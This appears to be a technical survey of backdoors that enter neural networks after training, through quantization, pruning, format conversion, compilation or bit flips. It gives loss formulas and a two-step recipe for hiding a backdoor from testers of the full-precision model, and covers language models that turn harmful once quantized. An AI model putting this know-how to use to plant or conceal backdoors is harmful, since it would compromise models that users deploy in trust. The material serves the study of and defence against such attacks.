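# Backdoors introduced after training through quantization, model conversion, compiled graphs and bit flips

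## From the trained model to the running model, and who can change it on the way

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In the attacks that researchers studied first, the attacker corrupts the training, and the network learns the hidden behaviour from doctored examples along with its ordinary task. Other attacks exploit what happens after training. Before a trained network runs on a phone, laptop or server, somebody usually compresses it, converts it to another file format, compiles it for a particular chip and loads it into memory. Each step changes the model somewhat. An attacker can plant a backdoor during one of these steps, or prepare a model in advance so that one of them activates dormant behaviour. Either way, the attacker exploits the difference between the model that somebody tested and its deployed form, meaning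 the model exactly as it runs, with its final weights, number format, list of operations, compiled code and hardware.

### Weights, triggers and two measurements

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds a second set of numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match known answers on a large set of examples. After that, the weights and biases stay fixed and make up most of a model file.

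In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a small network to show how a backdoor affects a model's outputs. The network had roughly 280,000 weights and classified handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They added a bright pixel, or a small patch of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of some training images, which is always dark in the originals, and gave those images false labels. In one version, the network learned to classify every marked digit as the next digit up, such as a marked 3 as a 4. The added pixel or patch is the trigger, the condition that activates the hidden behaviour.

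Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It was 99.50% for an honestly trained network and 99.52% for the backdoored one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model does what the attacker wants, here about 99.4% of the marked images. A buyer who tests only on ordinary digits would have no reason to prefer the network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor through the training data, but the same two measurements also apply to backdoors introduced after training.

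Both measures need some adjustment from case to case. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports the drop in clean accuracy that the backdoor causes, because this figure does not depend on how good the original model was. With language models there is often no single correct answer to count. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) puts 300 harmful requests to each model, has another language model grade the replies for harmfulness on a five-point scale, and counts a four or five as a success. The trigger in this attack is a change to the model rather than a pattern in the input, so the success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for the same model before the change.

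### The steps and the parties

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes the weights at full precision, as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, on a public site such as Hugging Face. Other people then publish their own versions. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. Wang and Buyya also found 738 groups in which different publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting, and in 98.1% of these groups no two publishers' files were identical. Most of that variation is probably innocent, since publishers choose different settings and sample texts when they compress a model, but it prevents users from spotting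 a tampered copy simply by noticing that it differs from another publisher's.

Re-uploaders can also pose as the original publisher. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a re-uploader who imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description page almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched information-stealing software. The attack used ordinary malware in a script rather than a backdoor in the model, but someone re-uploading a model with altered weights could use the same disguise.

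Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores weights in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, by rounding each to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model. The method affects who does the rounding. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need heavy computation, which one party usually runs once before distributing the result, from lighter ones that users run on their own machines. A third party usually quantizes models distributed in the GGUF format. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that a laboratory may sign its full-precision weights while users run a file that somebody else made from them. Of the 198 popular repositories the paper examined, none recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings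 behind the quantized file, so an outsider cannot repeat the conversion from the published record alone.

Quantization can change a model drastically even when no one tampers with it. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for local models, on 164 programming tasks. Six files solved none of the tasks and a seventh solved only six, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same results, which rules out tampering or corruption in those five. Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether the files worked. If broken models can pass through this step unnoticed, a working model with a hidden backdoor probably can too.

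**Pruning** shrinks a model by scoring each weight's importance, then removing the weights that score below a threshold or setting them to zero. The simplest score is the weight's absolute size. Wanda, another popular method, multiplies that size by the typical strength of the signal that reaches the weight, measured on a small set of sample texts. A common target is to zero half the weights. Egashira and colleagues chose pruning as a route of attack because vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, lets users prune a downloaded model before they run it. The person who prunes the model is then an ordinary user with no ill intent.

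**Format conversion.** A model built in one software framework often has to run in another. A converter translates the model's weights and its computational graph. The graph is the stored list of operations that the software executes, along with the connections between them. The converter replaces each operation with an equivalent in the new format, simplifies the graph and writes a new file. The equivalents do not always match one for one. For example, a single PyTorch operation that finds the largest value in each row becomes two operations in ONNX, a common exchange format. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 resolved bug reports about converters to ONNX and found that 33% of the reported failures involved models that behaved incorrectly after conversion. The share of all conversions that produce such models may be far lower.

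The people who make and host converters can change the model at this point, as can anyone who breaks into their systems. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take over a conversion service on Hugging Face. The attacker could then alter models that other people submitted and propose changes to any repository on the site while posing as the service's bot.

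**Compilation.** A deep learning compiler turns the computational graph into optimized code for a given processor. It merges operations, computes constants in advance and reorders arithmetic to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the original model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 and the compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but a chip rounds every intermediate result, so a different order of operations can give a slightly different answer. In the paper's tests of three compilers, compilation always changed the outputs, by about a millionth or less, but never changed the predicted labels on the sampled inputs.

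Few users read a compiler's source code. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways a malicious compiler could reach them: the user downloads a model that someone else compiled, installs a compiler without checking it, or uses a genuine compiler whose maintainers accepted a contribution containing hidden code. The third is plausible, since a malicious dependency once got into PyTorch.

**Loading into memory.** Finally, a runtime program reads the file, and the operating system places the weights in memory. The machine's administrator can change them there. In some circumstances, another user of the same machine can also change them without permission, using a technique called Rowhammer. Rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip can cause bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0.

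The order of these steps varies, and many models skip at least one. People who make GGUF files, for instance, convert the model first and quantize it afterwards. Clifford and colleagues mapped the route from raw data to running program and marked 24 points at which an attacker could insert a backdoor, 13 of them between the finished weights and the machine that runs them.

### Planting and activation

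Separating planting from activation helps show what an attacker has to do at each step. Planting is the step at which the attacker changes the model, and activation is the step at which the hidden behaviour becomes usable. In some attacks, months may pass between the two, and different people carry them out.

| Attack | Planting | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization-conditioned backdoor, and its relatives for pruning and compilation | Before publication, by whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | When an honest user quantizes, prunes or compiles the model |
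| Quantization-phase backdoor | During quantization, by whoever carries it out or controls the tool | During the same step |
| Graph backdoor | Whenever someone edits the stored list of operations, for example at conversion | When the edited graph runs |
| Compiler backdoor | During compilation, by a malicious compiler | During the same step |
| Bit-flip backdoor | While the model sits in memory, by another user of the machine | As soon as the flips are in place |

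*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack prepared before the model is compressed. A malicious trainer publishes an image classifier with a hidden backdoor. A tester, such as the maintainer of a model repository, examines the full-sized version with good detection methods and finds nothing. A deployer trusts that result and compresses the model, unknowingly activating the backdoor, then checks the model's accuracy and puts it to use. Even after compression, this classifier misbehaves only on images that carry the trigger patch. In the language-model attacks of Egashira and colleagues, no trigger is needed beyond compression, and the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary requests.

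An attacker can add a backdoor during quantization even if the published model is clean. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tamper with the code that decides whether each weight rounds up or down. The possible attackers they name include an outsider who hides code in an open-source tool, a dishonest deployment service and an employee with administrative rights.

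A backdoor introduced through compilation can depend on a malicious compiler or on a model prepared in advance. In *ImpNet*, the attacker controls the compiler, which adds operations that detect a trigger in the input and then replace the output, without changing the weights. Chen, Peng and colleagues instead used official, unmodified compilers and prepared a model in which the tiny numerical differences from compilation grow large enough to activate a backdoor. To a user, both attacks look like a model that was sound before compilation and unsound after it, but a trustworthy compiler would have helped only against the first.

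### How far "after training" is true

The phrase "after training" fits quantization-conditioned backdoors less well than the other attacks, because they are planted through training and only activated after all training has ended. The attacker in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* starts from a language model that someone else has trained and doesn't need the original training data. The attacker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, first to install the malicious behaviour and then to remove it from the full-precision version while keeping it in the quantized one. The attacker then uploads the model and has no control over what users do with it. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes the same roles for the attacker and users. In the attack on image classifiers by Tian and colleagues, the attacker controls training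 from the start, so the backdoor is planted during the original training.

The literature disagrees about how much else such an attacker must control. Chen, Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker has to control both the training and the quantization, but the threat models of the attacks themselves contradict this. Egashira and colleagues let the attacker study the quantization method but not modify it, and the trainer in Tian and colleagues' scenario does not control the compression either. The attacker does need to know or guess which method the deployer will use. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) distinguish an outsider, who publishes on a public site and can only target the common default methods, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the deployer's method in advance. They found that a backdoor built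 for one quantization method survives some others but not all, so it may fail if the attacker guesses wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues are therefore right on the narrower point that the attack depends on a particular quantization method.

Backdoors that rely on tampered rounding, edited graphs, malicious compilers or bit flips are both planted and activated after training. A quantization-conditioned backdoor, by contrast, is already dormant in the file its author published, and a tester can observe its effect by quantizing that file the way users will. If the attacker rewrites the rounding code or flips bits in a running server, the published file contains no backdoor, so examining it will not reveal the attack.

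## Why many different models round to the same quantized model

A quantization-conditioned backdoor can lie dormant in a published file because rounding discards information. Two full-precision models may differ in billions of weights and still produce the same quantized model.

### The range around each weight

Quantization software usually splits the weights into blocks and chooses one scale, s, for each block. The simplest method divides each weight w by s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

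ŵ = s × round(w / s)

The file stores the whole number and the scale, and the quantized model computes with ŵ in place of w. The software chooses s so that the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, lands on the highest whole number available. That number is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. (Some descriptions divide by 128 and 8 instead, which makes the steps slightly smaller.)

Rounding gives the whole number k whenever w / s lies between k − ½ and k + ½. Multiplying through by s gives the range of weights that share the quantized value ŵ = k × s:

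ŵ − s/2 ≤ w < ŵ + s/2

The range is exactly one step, s, wide. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1.27 and another weight is 0.304.

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive levels | 127 | 7 |
| Scale s | 1.27 / 127 = 0.01 | 1.27 / 7 ≈ 0.181 |
| Whole number stored for 0.304 | 30 | 2 |
| Value the quantized model uses | 0.30 | about 0.363 |
| Range with the same result | 0.295 to 0.305 | about 0.272 to 0.454 |

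The 4-bit range is about 18 times wider than the 8-bit range. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, about 41 different numbers fall inside the 8-bit range and about 743 inside the 4-bit range. The number of combinations multiplies across weights, so if each of 63 weights in a block had 41 choices, the block would have more than 10^100 full-precision versions with the same quantized form.

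The equivalence class of a quantized model is the set of all full-precision models that round to it. Dardini and colleagues write this set as the product of the individual weights' ranges. The set is a box with one dimension for each weight, and a model belongs to it if every weight lies within its own range. Someone who wants to change a model without changing its quantized form can therefore check each weight separately.

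This description holds only while the scale stays fixed. If the largest weight in the example grew from 1.27 to 1.40, the 8-bit scale would rise to about 0.011, and the unchanged weight of 0.304 would round to about 0.309 instead of 0.30. Egashira and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the largest weight in each block constant. They also freeze any weights that the quantization method leaves unquantized, because changes to those weights would remain in the quantized model.

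Some methods space their levels unevenly. NF4, a common 4-bit format, has sixteen levels that are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The boundary between two ranges is the midpoint between neighbouring levels, so small weights have less room to move than large ones. The simple box does not describe methods such as GPTQ, which adjust weights during quantization to reduce the error on sample texts.

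A few large weights also widen the range of every other weight in their block, because they raise the scale. Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2, a small language model with relatively many large weights, had ranges almost twice as wide as those of StarCoder-1b. Their attack also produced a larger gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour in Phi-2, but a comparison of two models cannot show that the wider ranges were the cause.

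### Same class, different behaviour

Models in the same class become identical after quantization but can behave differently before it. Dardini and colleagues prove this under weak assumptions. At least one weight must have a range of non-zero width, and changing that weight must affect at least one of the network's raw output scores for some input. The scores must also change continuously as the weights change, as they do in standard networks.

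The proof fixes such an input, holds all the other weights constant and varies the one weight across its range. Since the score depends on that weight, two values in the range give different scores. Both round to the same quantized value, so the two models belong to the same class but compute different functions.

Rounding can change a model's answer. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 1 by its single weight and answers "yes" if the result exceeds 0.302. With a weight of 0.304 it answers "yes", and with 0.296 it answers "no". At 8 bits both weights become 0.30, so both quantized models answer "no". Someone who tested the 0.304 model only at full precision would wrongly expect its quantized version to answer "yes".

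The proposition guarantees only that the scores differ on one input, and the difference may be far too small to matter. A classifier's label changes only if the gap between its two highest scores is smaller than the change that the ranges allow. The premises hold for practically any network, including harmless ones, so the proposition cannot be used to tell which models are dangerous. It also does not show that an attacker can produce a chosen difference, such as a model that writes secure code at full precision and insecure code once quantized. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges are not guaranteed to be wide enough to contain a benign version of a malicious quantized model. They found such versions by experiment, and results like these are the reason to take the attack seriously.

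### Differences by chance and by design

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, tested whether crude changes to a model could make it behave very differently once quantized. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In 40 runs, they added random noise to the weights, with its mean and spread matched to their own deliberate attack, and measured how much accuracy the model lost when quantized. The loss ranged from 0 to 13% according to their figure caption, but the maximum given in their text is 10%. They also trained ordinary backdoors into 40 AlexNets, using a white square as the trigger. Quantization changed the attack success rate by 7 to 12%, averaging about 9.6%.

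Deliberate training produced a much larger gap. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet18, another image classifier, to fail after quantization. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% at full precision to 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A ResNet18 trained without that goal stayed at 93.6%.

Simple arithmetic suggests why deliberately arranged rounding errors can have a much larger effect than random ones. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight, and the 8-bit scale is 0.01, as in the example. Rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.005 in either direction. If the shifts are independent and evenly spread, most of them cancel, and the typical error in the sum is about 0.09. If someone chooses the weights so that every shift has the same sign and the maximum size, the sum changes by 5. Real networks are more complicated,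 but training can coordinate many small shifts in a way that random noise almost never will.

Chance gaps are sometimes large. In Hong and colleagues' 4-bit results, the accuracy of an untampered MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, fell from 92.6% to 66.8%. In a ResNet18 with an ordinary backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 34.9% and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 75.4%. These drops look like general damage, in which the network loses part of what it had learned, including the backdoor. An attacker instead needs a new behaviour to appear after rounding while the rest of the model keeps working.

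In current language models, ordinary quantization does less visible damage. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy losses of at most 3.1 percentage points across five models. More answers change than the change in accuracy suggests, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 4-bit versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, about 2.5% to 6% of answers on two benchmarks flipped, while accuracy moved by less than two points. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 32.1% on a test of general knowledge both before and after quantization, although 2.9% of its answers had flipped. Some disagreement between a model and its quantized version is therefore normal and not in itself a sign of tampering.

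### When rounding restores what a model had forgotten

Quantization can also bring back a specific behaviour without any attacker. Developers sometimes use unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized them. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. Models unlearned with these four methods retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

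One method's results on the novels show the pattern. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how small the weight changes are relative to the rounding ranges. Unlearning typically uses a very low learning rate to avoid harming the rest of the model, so each training step changes the weights very little. Most weights then stay within their original 4-bit ranges and round to their old values, which makes the quantized unlearned model nearly the same as the quantized original. At 8 bits the ranges are much narrower, so more of the changes, and the forgetting they produce, survive rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample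 texts to reduce rounding error, gave almost the same 4-bit results on the news articles as simple rounding.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a lower figure for the news articles, a rise from about 13% to 54%. The difference comes largely from the choice of baseline. Their percentages match the average of Zhang and colleagues' published word-for-word scores for the four constrained methods, divided by the original model's score at full precision. Dividing by the original's score at 4 bits instead turns the 54% into about 92%. The 4-bit baseline is the better test of the explanation, which predicts that the unlearned model will return to the quantized original.

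Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, measured the weight changes directly in a Llama model with about a billion weights. Under two ordinary unlearning methods, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step. They treat half a step as the threshold for crossing into another range, but whether a weight crosses also depends on where it starts. In the 8-bit example, half a step is 0.005. A weight of 0.304 crosses the boundary at 0.305 if it grows by only 0.002, while a weight of 0.296 can grow by 0.008 and stay in the same range. The percentages probably understate how many weights crossed a boundary, since small changes that cross one must be far more common than large changes that don't.

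Wang and colleagues propose instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of possible weights where forgetting works, and that almost any small disturbance, including rounding, can push it out. The two explanations are compatible, but the scores fit Zhang and colleagues' account particularly well. After 4-bit quantization, the models' scores on knowledge they were meant to keep also moved towards those of the quantized original model, rising for some methods and falling for others. A return to the old rounded weights would produce this pattern, while a general sensitivity to disturbance would not obviously explain it.

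Some training methods can avoid this failure. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reproduces it at 4 bits on Llama 2 and proposes confining the training to small added matrices. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For the method in the table, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. However, the results depended heavily on the settings, and with another unlearning method the model's score on a truthfulness test collapsed. Ranjan and colleagues concentrated the changes in a few layers, where 5.6% of the weights moved by at least half a step. The methods in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) also kept most of their forgetting at 4 bits, though the KUDA method caused some loss of general ability.

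These repairs work by making changes that survive rounding. A quantization-conditioned attack on a language model instead relies on rounding to undo a change. The attacker trains the malicious behaviour away at full precision but keeps every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value, so rounding is certain to restore the behaviour.

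## Image classifiers with backdoors that quantization or pruning activates

The first quantization-conditioned backdoors were in image classifiers, and four groups published designs in 2021. Three groups each trained a single set of weights to behave harmlessly at full precision and maliciously once compressed. The fourth planted an ordinary backdoor and hid it from tests of the full-precision model. Li, Cai and colleagues named this kind of attack in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) and proposed a repair that changes how the weights are rounded.

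### Training both behaviours at once

The joint designs adapt quantization-aware training, which developers use to make a model tolerate rounding. At each training step, the software makes a rounded copy of the current weights, measures the copy's errors and adjusts the full-precision weights to reduce them. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the errors don't show which way to move the weight. The software therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustment. An attacker keeps this procedure and changes only what the rounded copy is trained to do.

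Hong and colleagues start from a clean, trained classifier and retrain it to minimise this quantity:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + λ × Σ [ α × CE(f(x′), y) + β × CE(Q(x′), t) ]

f is the full-precision model and Q is its quantized version. x is an ordinary image with true label y, x′ is an image with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. CE is cross-entropy, an error measure that falls as the model gives the stated label a higher probability. The sum runs over several bit widths so that the backdoor in one model works on users who choose different bit widths. The numbers λ, α and β set the weight of each part.

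- CE(f(x), y) keeps the full-precision model accurate on ordinary images.
- CE(f(x′), y) trains the full-precision model to give marked images their true labels, as if the trigger were not there.
- CE(Q(x′), t) trains the quantized model to give marked images the attacker's label.

The formula doesn't require the quantized model to classify ordinary images correctly, but the model mostly does because its weights stay close to those of the accurate full-precision model.

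The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Classifier | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
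| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

The test seems to count marked images that already belong to the attacker's class, so even a harmless classifier would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, the share of each dataset that belongs to that class. Most of the full-precision models in the 32-bit column score about the same. VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet score well above that, so some of the backdoor remains visible in their published files.

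VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is also the only case where the attack fails at 8 bits. Its success rate there is almost the same as at full precision, and it reaches 96.2% only at 4 bits, where the rounding ranges are much wider. The narrower ranges at 8 bits can't fully explain the failure, because the same architecture reaches 99.4% at 8 bits on Tiny ImageNet. In a smaller experiment, Hong and colleagues cut β from 1.0 to 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18. Success fell from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits but stayed at 100% at 4 bits, which is consistent with 8 bits leaving the attacker less room.

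A user checking accuracy on ordinary images would not have noticed the backdoor at 8 bits. The CIFAR-10 ResNet18 scored 93.3% at full precision and 91.4% at 8 bits. At 4 bits the Tiny ImageNet MobileNetV2 dropped to 14.8%, but an untampered one dropped to 2.0%, so the quantization itself caused the drop.

The same method also works without a patch in the image. Hong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 whose accuracy on one chosen class fell from 98.9% to zero when the model was quantized to 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed at 92.4%. They also tried to make quantization change the label a model gives to a single chosen image. At 8 bits, this worked for all ten images they tried with VGG16, but for only one with MobileNetV2.

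### A stealthier version that fails more often

Tian and colleagues use nearly the same loss but add a term that keeps the compressed model accurate on ordinary images. They assume that the deployer uses PyTorch's standard 8-bit tool and that the tester does not know the model will be compressed.

They worried that a detector might flag a full-precision model trained this way even while its backdoor was inactive. So in a second version, which they call distilled, they trained the full-precision model to reproduce all the probabilities that a clean classifier gives for each image, instead of just the correct label. They trained each classifier five times, with a different target class each time. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate after quantization, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

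| Images | Classifier | Standard version | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.1% ± 1.3 | 80.0% ± 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 98.4% ± 2.6 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 88.1% ± 19.8 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 100% ± 0.0 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 96.6% ± 6.5 | 73.9% ± 31.9 |

For the distilled version, the paper's claim that success exceeds 90% in most settings holds only if the pruning results are included. With quantization alone, success exceeds 90% in three of six settings. An average of 80% with a deviation of 37 points almost certainly means that four runs worked nearly perfectly and one failed. Such a failure need not stop an attacker, who can quantize each candidate privately and publish one that works.

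Even the standard version needed some tuning. For ResNet-18 and MobileNet, Tian and colleagues simulated quantization only in the later layers during training, although the deployer would quantize every layer. When they simulated it in every layer, average success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.1% to 42.3%.

### Planting the backdoor first and hiding it second

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) also began with joint training in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, but abandoned it. The accuracy of their 8-bit ResNet18 fell after about 50 passes through the training data and then fluctuated. Its attack success rate improved but also fluctuated, so they could not find a good point to stop training. They attribute this to the loss, whose terms push the same weights in opposite directions.

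In their two-step alternative, the attacker first trains an ordinary backdoor into the model by adding the trigger and a false label to about 1% of the training images. Both the full-precision model and its quantized version now contain the backdoor. The attacker keeps this model private and trains it further on images that contain the trigger but have their true labels, which removes the backdoor at full precision. During this training, a penalty discourages changes to the quantized weights. If an update leaves a weight more than half a rounding step from its starting value, the software moves it back to that limit. The quantization scales stay fixed.

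The half-step limit guarantees an unchanged quantized model only if the starting weights already lie close to their rounded values, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A weight near the edge of its rounding range can round differently after a small change, so the penalty has to prevent this. Later attacks on language models avoid the problem by centring the permitted range on the rounded value.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices, using three classifiers and three image datasets. In all nine combinations, the full-precision model gave the attacker's label to at most about 1% of marked images, while the 8-bit model gave it to between 98.8% and 100%. The results barely varied across ten repetitions. The attack also had a 99.5% success rate on both versions of PyTorch Mobile's quantization, one for PC processors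 and one for phone processors.

The main practical obstacle was speed, because the attacker has to run the quantized model throughout training. A TensorFlow Lite model took about six seconds per image on the researchers' PC, or 83 hours for one pass through CIFAR-10. The researchers wrote an emulator that does the same integer arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which cut each pass to about two minutes. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that it could not fix the weakness by adjusting the software, because it comes from the general design of post-training quantization.

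Joint training may not deserve its bad reputation. Ma and colleagues call it unstable, citing the journal version of Tian and colleagues' paper, which reports an average attack success of 88.4% with a deviation of 27.8 points for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They regard the restriction to later layers as a special setting, but with that restriction the standard version averaged at least 96.6% in every case. Hong and colleagues passed 94% at 8 bits in seven of eight cases, and their attack also exceeded 90% at 8 bits when *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) repeated it on an AlexNet prepared for CIFAR-10. Joint training can work, but it needs adjusting for each architecture, while one two-step recipe worked for every model Ma and colleagues tried.

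The remaining early design comes from Pan and colleagues' 2021 study of backdoored quantized networks in the model supply chain. According to Ma and colleagues, it also trains both behaviours at once, and it was tested on Pan and colleagues' own quantization code instead of a commercial tool. Its lowest success rate was 82.0%, for a VGG13 classifier on medical images of skin. Ma and colleagues suspect that its results vary as much as those of the other joint designs, but they base this on its similar loss, not on repeated runs.

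### When the deployer chooses different settings

Even a deployer who uses the 8-bit tool the attacker expected has to supply calibration images. The tool rounds both the weights and the values passed between layers, and it runs these images through the model to choose scales for those values. Tian and colleagues rounded only the weights during training to make the backdoor depend less on the deployer's images, but the images still had some effect. When the deployer calibrated a traffic-sign VGG-16 with photographs of house numbers, average success for the distilled version fell from 88.1% to 56.5%. With Chinese traffic signs, which look more like the training images, it was 79.4%.

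The two-step attack was less sensitive to the choice of calibration data. Ma and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with traffic sign images and still measured a 100% attack success rate, though they tested only one classifier this way.

A deployer can also choose how many weights share a scale. Layer-wise quantization uses one scale for a whole layer, while channel-wise quantization uses a separate scale for each filter, a small group of weights that responds to one pattern in the image. Switching between them changes the rounding range of almost every weight. Hong and colleagues tested how this affects their attack that destroys accuracy after quantization, but they did not test the backdoor. The attack failed when a ResNet18 was prepared for layer-wise quantization and the deployer chose channel-wise quantization at 8 bits, as the model kept its full 93.2% accuracy. When a ResNet18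 was prepared for channel-wise quantization and the deployer chose layer-wise, the attack still worked and accuracy fell to 10.2%.

They conclude that an attacker who trains for channel-wise quantization covers both cases, but their figures only partly support this. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell to 10% at 8 bits whichever scheme they trained it for, and the ResNet18 trained for channel-wise quantization kept 78.7% accuracy under layer-wise quantization at 7 bits. It is uncertain whether a backdoor, which needs one specific wrong answer, would transfer between schemes as easily as a general loss of accuracy.

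More sophisticated quantization methods gave mixed results. One of them, ACIQ, limits extreme values in the signals between layers. Hong and colleagues' main text reports about 99% backdoor success against it at 8 bits, but their appendix gives 12.0% for the same ResNet18, so it is unclear whether ACIQ stops the attack. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) tested more directly what happens when the victim's quantization method differs from the attacker's, and found 83.6% success in one case and 45.3% in another. The paper presents quantization as a new kind of trigger, although the 2021 designs had already used it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues criticise the trained designs for being sensitive to changes in rounding direction and in the signals between layers.

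### How pruning activates a backdoor

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, while pruning removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If the full model correctly labels an image containing the trigger but the pruned model gives it the attacker's label, the removed weights must have been suppressing the backdoor.

Suppose a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and the true class of an image containing the trigger scores 5. In response to the trigger, the filters that will survive pruning add 8 to the score of the attacker's class, while the filters that pruning will remove subtract 6. The attacker's class therefore scores 2, and the full model classifies the image correctly. After pruning, the attacker's class scores 8, and the model chooses it. Neither group of filters responds to ordinary images, so pruning barely changes accuracy on them.

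To plant a backdoor that pruning activates, the attacker has to predict which filters will be removed. With quantization, an attacker who knows the scale can check each weight separately. Pruning depends on comparisons between filters, and Tian and colleagues assume a tool that also searches for the best share of filters to remove from each layer, judging the results on sample images. The tool's choice depends on the finished model, which doesn't exist when the attacker starts training.

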